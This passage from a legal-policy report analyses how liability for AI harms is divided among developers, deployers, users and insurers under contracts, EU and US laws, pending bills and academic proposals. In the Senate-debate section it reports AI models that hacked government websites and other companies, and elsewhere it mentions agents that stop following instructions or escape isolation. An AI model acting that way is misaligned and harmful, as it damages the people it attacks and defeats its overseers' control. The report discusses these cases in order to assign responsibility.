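Insurance determines whether a hospital or small business can afford the risks it accepts in a contract. Ordinary liability policies often covered AI accidents simply because they did not mention AI. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to approve exclusions for AI-related claims, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

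A clinic with such an exclusion could owe an AI developer an indemnity that its insurance wouldn't cover. If the clinic went bankrupt, the developer would have to pay its own share of the damages despite the indemnity, and the patient might never recover the clinic's share.

Other insurers have offered cover designed for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for legal claims caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. Suppose a hospital's model finds 95 percent of tumours when the policy begins but only 85 percent a year later. Such a policy could cover claims resulting from the decline, but it might not cover claims from patients whose tumours the model would have missed even at 95 percent. Unlike a blanket exclusion, it would still give both the hospital and the insurer a reason to keep measuring the error rate.

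### Deliberate shifting or ordinary practice?

Most of these clauses look like ordinary contract practice. Software companies sold products "as is" and capped their liability long before chatbots existed. ConductAtlas' *User Must Not Solely Rely on Output Accuracy* (2026) counts clauses of that type on 282 of the 352 platforms it tracks. An automated count is weak evidence, but it is consistent with OpenAI's terms being typical. A common clause can still shift losses to people who can do little about them, and consumers can't find better terms elsewhere if nearly every competitor uses the same wording.

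The text of a contract would not be enough to prove that a company deliberately shifted risk to users. Boeing's records showed that it knew a pilot had reacted too slowly in a simulator, yet it resisted further training. Comparable evidence against an AI developer would be an internal test showing that users missed most of a model's errors, followed by a decision to rely on users to catch them instead of paying for an inexpensive fix. The California cases may produce such evidence, or they may show that OpenAI had good reason to think its safeguards worked.

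Relying on the customer makes the most sense when the customer knows something the developer doesn't. A hospital knows its own scanners and patients, so a developer can fairly ask it to test a model on them. An employer knows which of its payments an agent should never make without approval. The case for shifting risk is much weaker when an individual has to notice an error that leaves no visible sign, or take responsibility for an agent that has stopped following instructions. Only the developer can see how often these failures happen across all its users, and the contract doesn't require it to tell them.

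## How do recent laws divide duties among developers, deployers and users?

A statute can void parts of a contract and bind people who never signed one. Since 2024 the European Union, the United Kingdom and some American states have passed laws that divide responsibility for AI, and members of the US Congress have proposed several more. Most of these laws give deployers or users duties without reducing the developer's. The main exception is the RISE Act, a bill in Congress that would largely replace the developer's responsibility with that of a doctor or lawyer.

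### Training and oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules that companies must follow before anyone is hurt. Article 4, on training, covers every kind of AI system. Its original wording, available in SpringLex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required developers and deployers to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among the people who operate AI for them. AI literacy means knowing enough to use a system sensibly and recognise its risks.

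The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty in July. Companies must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The legislators thought the stricter duty was unsuitable for some companies and especially burdensome for small ones. A hospital could probably comply by offering radiologists a course suited to their experience and patients, even if some radiologists learn little. General courses did little to improve supervision in the experiments described earlier, so the change may reduce safety less than it appears to.

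Articles 14 and 26 require more but cover only "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for hiring or credit scoring, and AI in products such as medical devices that need independent approval before sale. The diagnostic model in the hospital example would normally qualify. The 2026 regulation postponed both articles to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

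Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The radiologist must be able to understand the model's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its results, and override or stop it. The design must also help her stay aware of automation bias. A developer can build safeguards into the product or specify ones for the deployer to carry out. For example, it might hide the model's marks until she has recorded her own reading, or instruct the hospital to have a second doctor read every scan.

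Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with enough competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the model and keep its logs for at least six months. If the model seems to endanger patients even when staff follow the instructions, the hospital must stop using it and alert the developer and regulators. An employed radiologist has no separate duty under this article, and neither does someone who uses AI for private purposes.

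The hospital's duties supplement the developer's. Under Article 9, a developer must remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and may rely on information and training only for the risks that remain. Comment l of the 1998 Restatement puts design and warnings in the same order. The remaining risk must also be acceptable, but the developer judges this first. If it overestimates how many of the model's errors radiologists will catch, it may accept a risk that called for a better design.

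The 2026 regulation could shift the balance of duties slightly toward deployers. It allows the European Commission to limit developers' duties, including those in Article 14, if product-specific rules already give equal protection. This power does not extend to deployers' duties under Article 26. If the Commission overestimated the protection that medical-device rules give, a hospital might receive a model that was harder to supervise and would still have to supervise it.

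A deployer can also take on a developer's duties, for example by turning a general-purpose chatbot into a diagnostic tool. The original developer must then share what it knows about the system's limitations and failures, and give the deployer technical access for testing. But it doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use, such as a ban on medical diagnosis, may therefore be enough to remove the duty.

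A developer can be at fault even when a user misuses its system. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer breaks this rule if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result of its system and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against them, taking foreseeable misuse into account. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose, and both can be at fault for the same image.

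Regulators enforce the Act. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a reproduction of the amended text, lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3 percent for breaches of most other duties. The Act sets no EU-wide maximum fine for breaching Article 4, so each country sets its own penalty. An injured person can complain to a regulator but cannot claim damages under the Act itself.

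### European product liability for software

Victims can seek damages under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The directive treats software as a product, while American courts are still debating whether it is one. It covers AI systems whether customers install them or use them over the internet, but it excludes free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

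Under the directive, an injured person can sue without proving negligence. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the destruction of private data, but not reputational harm or purely financial loss. Developers cannot limit this liability by contract, so a cap like OpenAI's would not reduce an injured consumer's claim.

Under the directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was partly at fault, but the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount if a third party was. If the diagnostic model was defective and the radiologist was also careless, the patient could collect all of her damages from the developer, which could then seek a contribution from the hospital or the radiologist under national law. If this rule had applied in *Benavides* and the court had found the car defective, Tesla would have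 owed the whole $129 million in compensation instead of 33 percent of it, though probably no punitive damages.

Courts consider instructions and warnings when they decide how much safety people can expect from a product. According to the directive's recitals, however, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Manufacturers must also allow for foreseeable misuse, including a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Justice Abrams reached much the same conclusion in *Uloth*.

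The patient would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the model was defective. It also presumes a defect if the model obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 14 applies, a patient might rely on the presumption about safety requirements if radiologists could not override the model's results.

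One missed tumour is probably not an obvious malfunction. But if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. She doesn't have to explain how the model works. The developer can rebut the presumption, for instance with evidence that a sound model would have missed the tumour too. In most countries, the developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

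The directive does not cover negligence by the hospital or the radiologist. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume that a breach of duty caused what the AI did. Such breaches included a professional user's failure to follow instructions or monitor a high-risk system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims against deployers and users still depend on each country's negligence law.

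### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, then delayed it and replaced it before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law, SB26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

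When a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in it. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce such duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Companies first get 60 days to correct a violation, unless they are repeat offenders, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*.

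The law gives individuals no new right to sue, but the summary of the Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-189* describes a rule for dividing fault when someone sues for discrimination under existing state law. Suppose a company uses an AI tool to screen job applicants, and the tool unfairly rejects older people. A jury awards one of them $100,000 and assigns 60 percent of the fault to the developer and 40 percent to the employer. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains that fault depends on each party's own conduct and that the law adds no joint liability beyond what already exists. The developer therefore owes $60,000. If its contract required the employer to reimburse that sum, the clause would be void. This removes one of the main ways developers pass liability to customers, though only in discrimination cases.

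The developer owes nothing if the employer used the tool for an unintended purpose, such as choosing whom to dismiss. This responsibility is narrower than in ordinary product law, which usually covers foreseeable misuse as well. The exception gives developers a reason to define the intended purpose narrowly, but doing so may not help them much, because Taft's account of the exception also refers to how the developer documented, marketed and advertised the tool. A manual that states a narrow purpose might not protect a developer whose advertisements promoted the wider use.

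California's AB 316 is much shorter and covers every kind of harm. Under the State of California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The state assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*. The rule took effect in January 2026.

The law applies to users as much as to companies. In the hospital example, neither the developer nor the radiologist could escape liability by arguing that the model had acted on its own. But the patient would still have to prove negligence or a defect, since the law creates no new claim. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that they did not cause it. According to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws, they can also present evidence of other people's comparative fault.

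AB 316 therefore stops a developer from blaming the AI, but the developer can still blame the user. Some of Nguyen's mock jurors, when told they could not assign fault to the AI, moved the AI's share of the fault to the user or the victim. Nothing in AB 316 would prevent a real jury from doing the same.

### Two opposite bills in Congress

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in June 2025. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate that autumn. They would have very different effects on the hospital case:

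| | RISE Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer was careless | Immune if it made the required disclosures and was not reckless | Liable |
| Developer disclosed a flaw instead of fixing it cheaply | Immune unless this was reckless | Liable for the unsafe design |
| Hospital used the model as intended | State law decides | Not liable under the bill if the developer can be sued and can pay |
| Contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability | No rule | Void |

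The RISE Act would make a developer immune from civil claims over an AI error when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used its product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour and a model card describing its training data, testing and limits. It would also have to tell professionals clearly about known weaknesses. According to the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis (2025), professionals would keep their duty to check the AI's output and stand behind their advice.

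The case for the bill is that professionals can judge AI better than the public can if they know its weaknesses. Many developers now publish less than the bill would require.

But disclosure would replace the duty to fix the flaw. A developer that knew its model missed tumours near the diaphragm could describe the flaw and avoid spending $200,000 on retraining, unless a court thought that choice reckless. The patient would lose her claim against the developer. Depending on the state, the hospital and radiologist would pay the developer's share of the damages, or she would bear that loss herself.

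The bill also gives a developer that discovers a serious flaw 30 days to update its documents. After that, the developer loses immunity for any harm that the missing update causes. This may discourage developers from looking for flaws, because the deadline applies only to flaws they discover. The bill counters this only partly, by requiring model cards to be at least as rigorous as those of other companies in the industry.

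The proposed AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. Individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general could bring claims, including for financial loss and emotional distress. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or a dangerous defect. Liability for a dangerous defect would be strict and would extend to misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee.

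Under the bill, a plaintiff who alleged a bad design would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative. But a court could infer a defect from the accident if accidents of that kind usually result from defects. This would help plaintiffs who can show that software failed but not why. An obvious danger would excuse a missing warning but not an unsafe design, so the bill follows *Micallef* rather than *Campo*. Courts would presume that no danger is obvious to a child.

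The bill's definition of a deployer is broad enough to include both the hospital and an individual user. Either would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the model. An inattentive radiologist has done neither, but the patient could probably still sue her for malpractice, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

Deployers would take on one new risk. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the hospital could have to pay for a design flaw it could not have found. The patient would be better protected, and hospitals would have a reason to avoid developers that could not pay a large judgment.

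### The Senate's autumn debate

Senators took up liability again in September 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked government websites and other companies. *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) describes Hawley's plan to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. On 1 October, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill covering civil and criminal liability for such hacking.

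Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence. A developer that skips a cheap security test may be negligent, but it is usually reckless only if it knew of a serious risk and ignored it. The same applies to a user who gives an agent too much access. At a hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm told senators that state tort law could already hold companies accountable and urged them to make developers strictly liable. Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee were more concerned about falling behind China.

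Other senators were negotiating a broader bill with a "duty of care" for developers. Under one option, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A duty that only the government can enforce would not by itself help an injured person sue. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on the wording, that could displace the rules in California and Colorado. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that the negotiators were divided over how far to go.

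In October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. None of these federal proposals had become law by early December. The RISE Act was still in committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, and at the end of August PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* listed that bill only as introduced. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

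### Self-driving cars in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects users more directly, but only in cars that the government has authorised as self-driving. For each authorised car, a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The government's safety principles must aim for these cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June 2025, ministers said they planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. Autopilot as McGee used it would not qualify as self-driving, because the driver had to supervise it constantly.

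Under the Act, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, that person is not criminally liable for how it drives. If it runs a red light, regulators can fine the company or suspend its authorisation. The user must still be fit and licensed to drive, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

The car may issue a "transition demand" for the user to take over. It must give a signal that the user can perceive and enough time to prepare, keep driving safely in the meantime, and deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The user's immunity lasts until they take control or the time runs out. If a car allows ten seconds and runs a red light after six, the user has committed no offence. If the user is still ignoring the demand after fifteen seconds, they are legally responsible for the driving again, but the company must still have built a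 car that can handle this safely.

The user's duty to respond is therefore in addition to the company's duty. The British Act requires the company to plan for missed handovers, unlike the autopilot certification rules that Elish criticised.

This immunity covers only criminal offences. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people injured by a car that was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. Victims who were partly at fault receive less. A policy may exclude an owner's own injuries if the owner failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

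The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way likely to make people think it can safely drive itself. The offence appears to cover advertising like the 2016 Tesla video that the plaintiffs cited in *Benavides*.

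## Which liability rules would give every party a reason to take care?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other allies of President Trump want to rely on existing liability law, not new rules, to make AI developers careful. But few precedents establish how careful developers must be, or whether they or the people who deploy AI should pay for the harm, according to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates the basic economic principle that if several parties can each reduce a risk, a rule that exempts one of them gives that party a reason to take too little care. Five proposals for improving current law differ most in what users must do and in who pays when nobody was careless.

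### Duties that make supervision workable

Htin would keep negligence as the basic rule but define more precisely what it requires. A law that orders doctors to check patterns no person can see guarantees that they will break it, so the proposal puts duties on the companies that can make supervision possible:

- Deployers must give the supervisor a job that a person can actually do.
- Developers must show that their product is robust and that people can supervise it.
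- Both must monitor the system after release and report serious failures.

The hospital would have to slow the radiologist down at the right moment, for example by hiding the model's marks until she has recorded her own reading. It would also have to run simulations in which the model fails. If it did neither, the patient could point to a specific breach.

If nobody could explain why the model missed the tumour, the court would presume that the developer was negligent. The patient would no longer have to identify the flaw, which many plaintiffs in Mello and Guha's study lost because they could not do. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk-management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

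That may make the presumption too easy to escape. In its framework, NIST tells companies to measure and manage risks but sets no maximum error rate, so a developer could document every step and still sell a model that misses too many tumours. Htin cites a Texas law protecting companies that follow such frameworks, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so it is a poor precedent for a patient's lawsuit.

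Htin's partial answer is that following a standard would count as evidence of care but would not prove it, and that a developer would be negligent if it learned of a flaw after release and failed to fix it. Because a software update costs much less than recalling a car, developers could seldom argue that a fix was too expensive.

The reporting duty may be the most useful part of the proposal. Suppose 200 hospitals use the model, and it causes ten injuries a year by missing tumours near the diaphragm. The average hospital would see one such injury every twenty years and might well put it down to bad luck. A central database could reveal the pattern within a year or two, after which developers of similar models could not claim ignorance.

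Htin would also require models in high-stakes work to display their uncertainty and highlight the data behind each answer. But in one experiment described earlier, a biased model misled clinicians despite visual explanations. A court should ask whether a display helps people catch errors, not just whether the product has one. Even if both companies had met all these duties, the patient would still bear her own loss.

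### A shield for users

*Whodunit?*, Pearson's 2026 comment in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, proposes protecting most end users from negligence claims. Anyone suing a user over something an AI model did would have to prove recklessness, which Pearson defines as thinking of the danger and ignoring it. If the user was merely careless, the developer would pay. If a different company had brought the model to market, that company would pay instead, because it could have trained the users. Pearson does not say clearly whether either company would also pay when nobody was careless.

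Users would lose the liability shield if they had expertise in AI, if the same model had already caused similar harm under their supervision, or if they chose a model plainly designed to be dangerous.

Pearson's best argument is that making users liable could discourage harmless uses of AI. A user who fears liability but cannot tell which requests are risky may avoid many safe ones. The developer sees the same mistakes across its whole user base, so it can block the dangerous requests and allow the rest. Pearson imagines an elderly blogger who is sued for defamation after repeating an AI system's false accusation, perhaps without knowing that she was using AI. It is hard to see how liability would teach her to take more care.

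But this protection also covers people who could easily have prevented the harm. A radiologist who approved forty scans without opening them would not be liable if the danger never occurred to her, while a colleague who worried about errors and took the risk would be. This is close to the escape from professional duties that Selbst warned about.

If the jury divided fault as before, the radiologist's $20,000 would move to the developer, which would then owe $70,000 instead of $50,000. Pearson leaves open whether the hospital also counts as an end user. If it does, the developer might owe all of the damages.

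His precedent for the shield, *United States v. Cohen* (2024), is weak. A federal judge declined to sanction a lawyer who had cited fake cases generated by Google Bard. But the lawyer had received the cases from his client, Michael Cohen, and had not used Bard himself. The judge also needed to find bad faith, not just negligence, before imposing sanctions.

The bigger problem is that the rule, though meant to protect users, gives companies what Pearson calls "an easy out." A company could make every new user complete a tutorial on the model's weaknesses. Those users would then know enough to lose the rule's protection, and liability would return to them. Yet the general lessons about AI described earlier did little to make people better at catching errors.

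Pearson replies that writing a tutorial would force companies to think about their models' faults and disclose them. A court could keep that benefit by removing the shield only if the tutorial covered the specific error and the developer could show that people who took it usually caught such errors.

### Designing as if nobody is supervising

In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) would also free individual users from liability for ordinary carelessness, but she says much more about what companies must do instead. A human in the loop takes part in a particular decision, as the radiologist does when she reads a scan. Tschider wants safety to depend on the people outside the loop, who choose the data, design the model, test it and review its performance.

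She proposes a federal statute that would require developers to make AI safe assuming nobody will supervise it. A developer could count on a human only after showing that it had designed the system for that person. For example, it would have to give a radiologist a different task from the model's, let her see what the model was doing, and help her recognise dangerous malfunctions.

In the earlier calculation under the Hand formula, the developer could decline a $3 million fix if radiologists caught 80 of the model's 100 errors a year. Under Tschider's approach, the court would instead start from the $10 million of harm that those 100 errors would cause if nobody caught them. The developer would have to pay for the fix or show that it had made the radiologists' job workable.

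The assumption can also lead to overspending on safety. If radiologists do catch 80 of the errors, the $3 million fix prevents only $2 million of harm. Tschider's exception for well-designed supervision reduces this waste, but it requires evidence of good design. Evidence of how many errors people catch would make the calculation more accurate.

Tschider would also make it easier for the patient to sue:

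- AI would count as a product.
- If the developer had skipped a required step, such as a risk assessment, the patient would not have to propose a safer design.
- The developer would have to keep its design records for at least ten years, including designs it rejected.
- Courts would refuse to enforce contracts that transfer liability to individuals, such as a clause that makes a consumer use output at their "sole risk".

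The hospital would have to investigate the model before licensing it and would be responsible for the risks it found and tolerated. If it did not investigate, it would be responsible for every risk. That gives the hospital a strong reason to ask for error rates, but the penalty is harsh, because a small clinic that skipped the assessment might have to pay for a flaw that no assessment would have revealed. Tschider says, however, that she does not want to punish deployers for undiscoverable flaws.

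A user would still be liable for reckless or intentional harm. Tschider's example is a driver who does nothing after an autonomous car malfunctions repeatedly. She writes mainly about consumers, so it isn't clear that she would excuse the radiologist from an ordinary malpractice claim.

The full plan requires Congress to pass a statute and, preferably, create a new agency. Tschider accepts that this may be politically impossible, but courts could adopt some of her rules on contracts and proof without a statute. She wrote that Tesla had defeated most lawsuits by making drivers responsible for correcting the car's mistakes, but in *Benavides* a jury has since found the company partly liable despite its instructions to drivers.

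### Strict liability for developers

Deven Desai, a professor of business law, defends strict liability for AI developers in *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, 2026). He starts from an 1868 British ruling that anyone who keeps something likely to do "mischief if it escapes" must pay for the damage if it does. American courts apply a similar rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Desai thinks this rule could apply to a company that loses control of an AI system it was supposed to keep isolated. AI companies' own warnings about their most advanced models would strengthen the case.

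However, the rule does not cover activities in common usage. It might apply to an experimental model that escapes from a laboratory, but probably not to a diagnostic tool in hundreds of hospitals or a chatbot with millions of users. Legislators would have to extend strict liability to such widely used systems, as a New Jersey bill would do for chatbot providers, according to The National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

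A European Parliament study from July 2025 recommends strict liability for high-risk AI. According to the French firm DDG, the study argues that strict liability would give developers and users a reason to reduce risk, make lawsuits cheaper and make the risk easier to insure. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems* says the scheme would cover more kinds of damage than the Product Liability Directive. The law professor Guido Noto La Diega also favours moving EU law towards strict liability, arguing that making negligence easier to prove is not enough when language models behave unpredictably and people rely on autonomous agents. Yao generally prefers to examine fault, but accepts that strict liability serves victims better when no evidence survives of how the person and the AI worked together.

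In the hospital example, the developer would owe the patient $100,000 if the model had caused the radiologist to miss the tumour. The patient would not have to prove that the developer should have tested more or chosen better data. The developer would also have a reason to look for safer methods that no court could yet require.

Htin calls strict liability for unforeseeable risks a tax on innovation. The objection is strongest for tools that make people safer overall. Suppose 1,000 patients have tumours, and doctors working alone miss 100 of them. With the model, the doctors find 70 of those 100 but miss 20 others that they would have found alone, so they miss 50 in total. Under strict liability, the developer owes $2 million for the 20 tumours its model caused doctors to miss and receives nothing for the 70 it helped them find.

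The developer would have to add that $2 million to its price. Under negligence law, a hospital that kept using unaided doctors would owe nothing for mistakes they made despite taking reasonable care, so it might turn down the safer system. Strict liability does give the developer a reason to investigate those 20 cases, and the model prevents $5 million of harm overall, far more than the $2 million in liability. But most of that benefit goes to patients, so the hospital will pay for it only if patients, insurers or regulators reward it for missing fewer tumours.

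Pearson also rejects strict product liability, partly because it could slow AI development. Yet he would make developers pay for harm caused by careless users, and he expects competition and profits to keep them investing. By the same reasoning, competition and profits would keep developers investing under strict liability too.

A developer that releases an open model for anyone to download cannot monitor every copy, make users install updates or charge each of them for the risk. Htin fears that strict liability could stifle such projects. By contrast, Fernandez (2023) wanted strict liability for general-purpose AI and wanted the EU's proposed rules to cover even non-commercial open-source systems. She wrote *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks.

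The EU's exemption for non-commercial open-source software is a compromise, because victims can still sue a company that builds a product on the software. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* gives the example of a faulty AI model that makes a car hit someone. If the model were exempt, its developer would not be liable, but the carmaker could be. A company that built a diagnostic tool on a free model and sold it to the hospital could also be liable for the model's defects. If the hospital downloaded the model and adapted it for its own use, the patient would probably have to sue the hospital.

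Strict liability does little if the developer cannot pay damages. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that many AI legal services come from young companies with few assets. Compulsory insurance would help to pay victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that there is a reason to make developers more liable for a certain kind of harm if insurers are very effective at reducing it. But insurance makes developers more careful only if insurers charge the unsafe ones more or require them to improve.

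Strict liability could make the developer pay the patient but let it recover part of the money from the radiologist if she had approved the scan without opening it. Under manufacturer residual liability, the developer would pay only if nobody else had been negligent.

### Making each careless party liable for the whole loss

Nguyen and colleagues would change how victims collect damages but keep the existing standard of reasonable care. Their rule would apply when two or more parties deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together cause a single, unintended harm. Each party would be liable for the whole award, reduced by the victim's own share of the fault. The rule might not cover the model in the hospital example because it only marks scans, so we will assume that it also writes a report on each one.

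Joint liability partly corrects for the shift of blame from the AI system to its user. In the case of the leaked novel, if the editor had no money and there were no joint liability, the author would collect $25,000 less under Juror C's division of fault than under Juror A's. With joint liability, he could collect $75,000 under Juror C's division or $90,000 under Juror A's, a difference of $15,000. That difference remains because Juror C assigned more blame to the author himself, which joint liability doesn't change.

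Joint liability could tempt a jury to find a rich company slightly at fault so that the victim gets paid. After learning the rule, one mock juror raised the company's share of fault from zero to 10 percent, which increased the amount it could owe from nothing to $90,000, but such changes were rare. Learning the rule raised the chance that jurors would find the company at fault by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, although the data are consistent with anything from a 6.4-point fall to a 7.5-point rise. The researchers did not tell jurors who could afford to pay, whereas jurors in a real trial may guess that an AI company has more money than its user.

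Nguyen and colleagues find precedents in Nevada and Oregon, which generally limit each defendant to its own share of the damages but keep joint liability for some harm from hazardous substances.

The rule can also burden users. If the developer and hospital were both bankrupt, the radiologist could owe the patient the full $100,000, even though the jury assigned her only 20 percent of the fault. If she had been careful, she would owe nothing. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule could be costly for smaller AI companies, but they think it would be worthwhile because it would give companies of every size a stronger reason to prevent harm and insure against it.

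Legislators could spare most users by applying joint liability only to a party with more than half of the fault, as some states do. But no party in the hospital example has more than half, so if the developer went bankrupt, the patient would lose the developer's $50,000 share, as she would without joint liability.

Courts could address some of the leakage more directly by treating the AI's conduct as its deployer's own, much as they hold an employer liable for an employee's conduct. In one Pennsylvania case, the court added an employee's 19 percent of the fault to the employer's 45 percent. Nguyen and colleagues discuss this approach without fully endorsing it. Unlike joint liability, it could also protect a victim who would otherwise bear part of the AI's blame.

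### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Who bears residual harm | What the user must still do | How third parties get paid | What a court must measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Htin: three duties | The third party | Take reasonable care in a workable job | By suing careless companies or users, with a presumption against the developer for unexplained harm | Whether supervision was workable and the developer followed a recognised standard |
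| Pearson: user shield | Unclear | Avoid recklessness, and take reasonable care if the shield does not apply | By the developer or the company that marketed the model, or by a reckless user | What the user knew and thought |
| Tschider: humans outside the loop | Usually the third party | Avoid reckless or intentional harm | By suing the developer over its design, or the deployer over risks it accepted | How safe the system is without supervision, and whether each company took the required steps |
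| Strict liability | The developer | Take reasonable care, if the developer can recover money from careless users | By the developer, without proof of fault | Whether the AI caused the harm |
| Nguyen and colleagues: joint liability | The third party | Take reasonable care or risk owing the whole award | By any careless party that can pay | Who was careless, and each party's share of the fault |

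No proposal in the table gives everyone enough reason to take care. Pearson and Tschider would remove most of the user's financial reason to be careful. Htin's rules and joint liability give developers little reason to do research beyond what a court would require. Strict liability gives them that reason, but it can make hospitals and users careless if the developer always bears the full cost.

Some of the rules work better together. A developer could be strictly liable to the patient but recover money from a hospital that had made supervision impossible, or from a radiologist who had not opened the scan. The developer would then have a reason to improve the model, the hospital to design the job well, and the radiologist to look at the scan. Joint liability could protect the patient if one of several careless parties went bankrupt. Pearson's shield would fit badly with this arrangement, because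 it would excuse the radiologist even though opening the scan would have taken her almost no effort.

The combined rule would still need a way to decide what harm the model had caused. For a visible tumour, a court could ask how many radiologists find it without AI. That comparison does not work for a model that predicts cancer from textures no person can see. If the court compares the result with what a doctor would have done alone, the developer never pays for a missed prediction, because the doctor could not have made it either. If the court compares it with what a better model would have done, it must decide how good that model should have been, and the patient must again argue about what design was reasonable.
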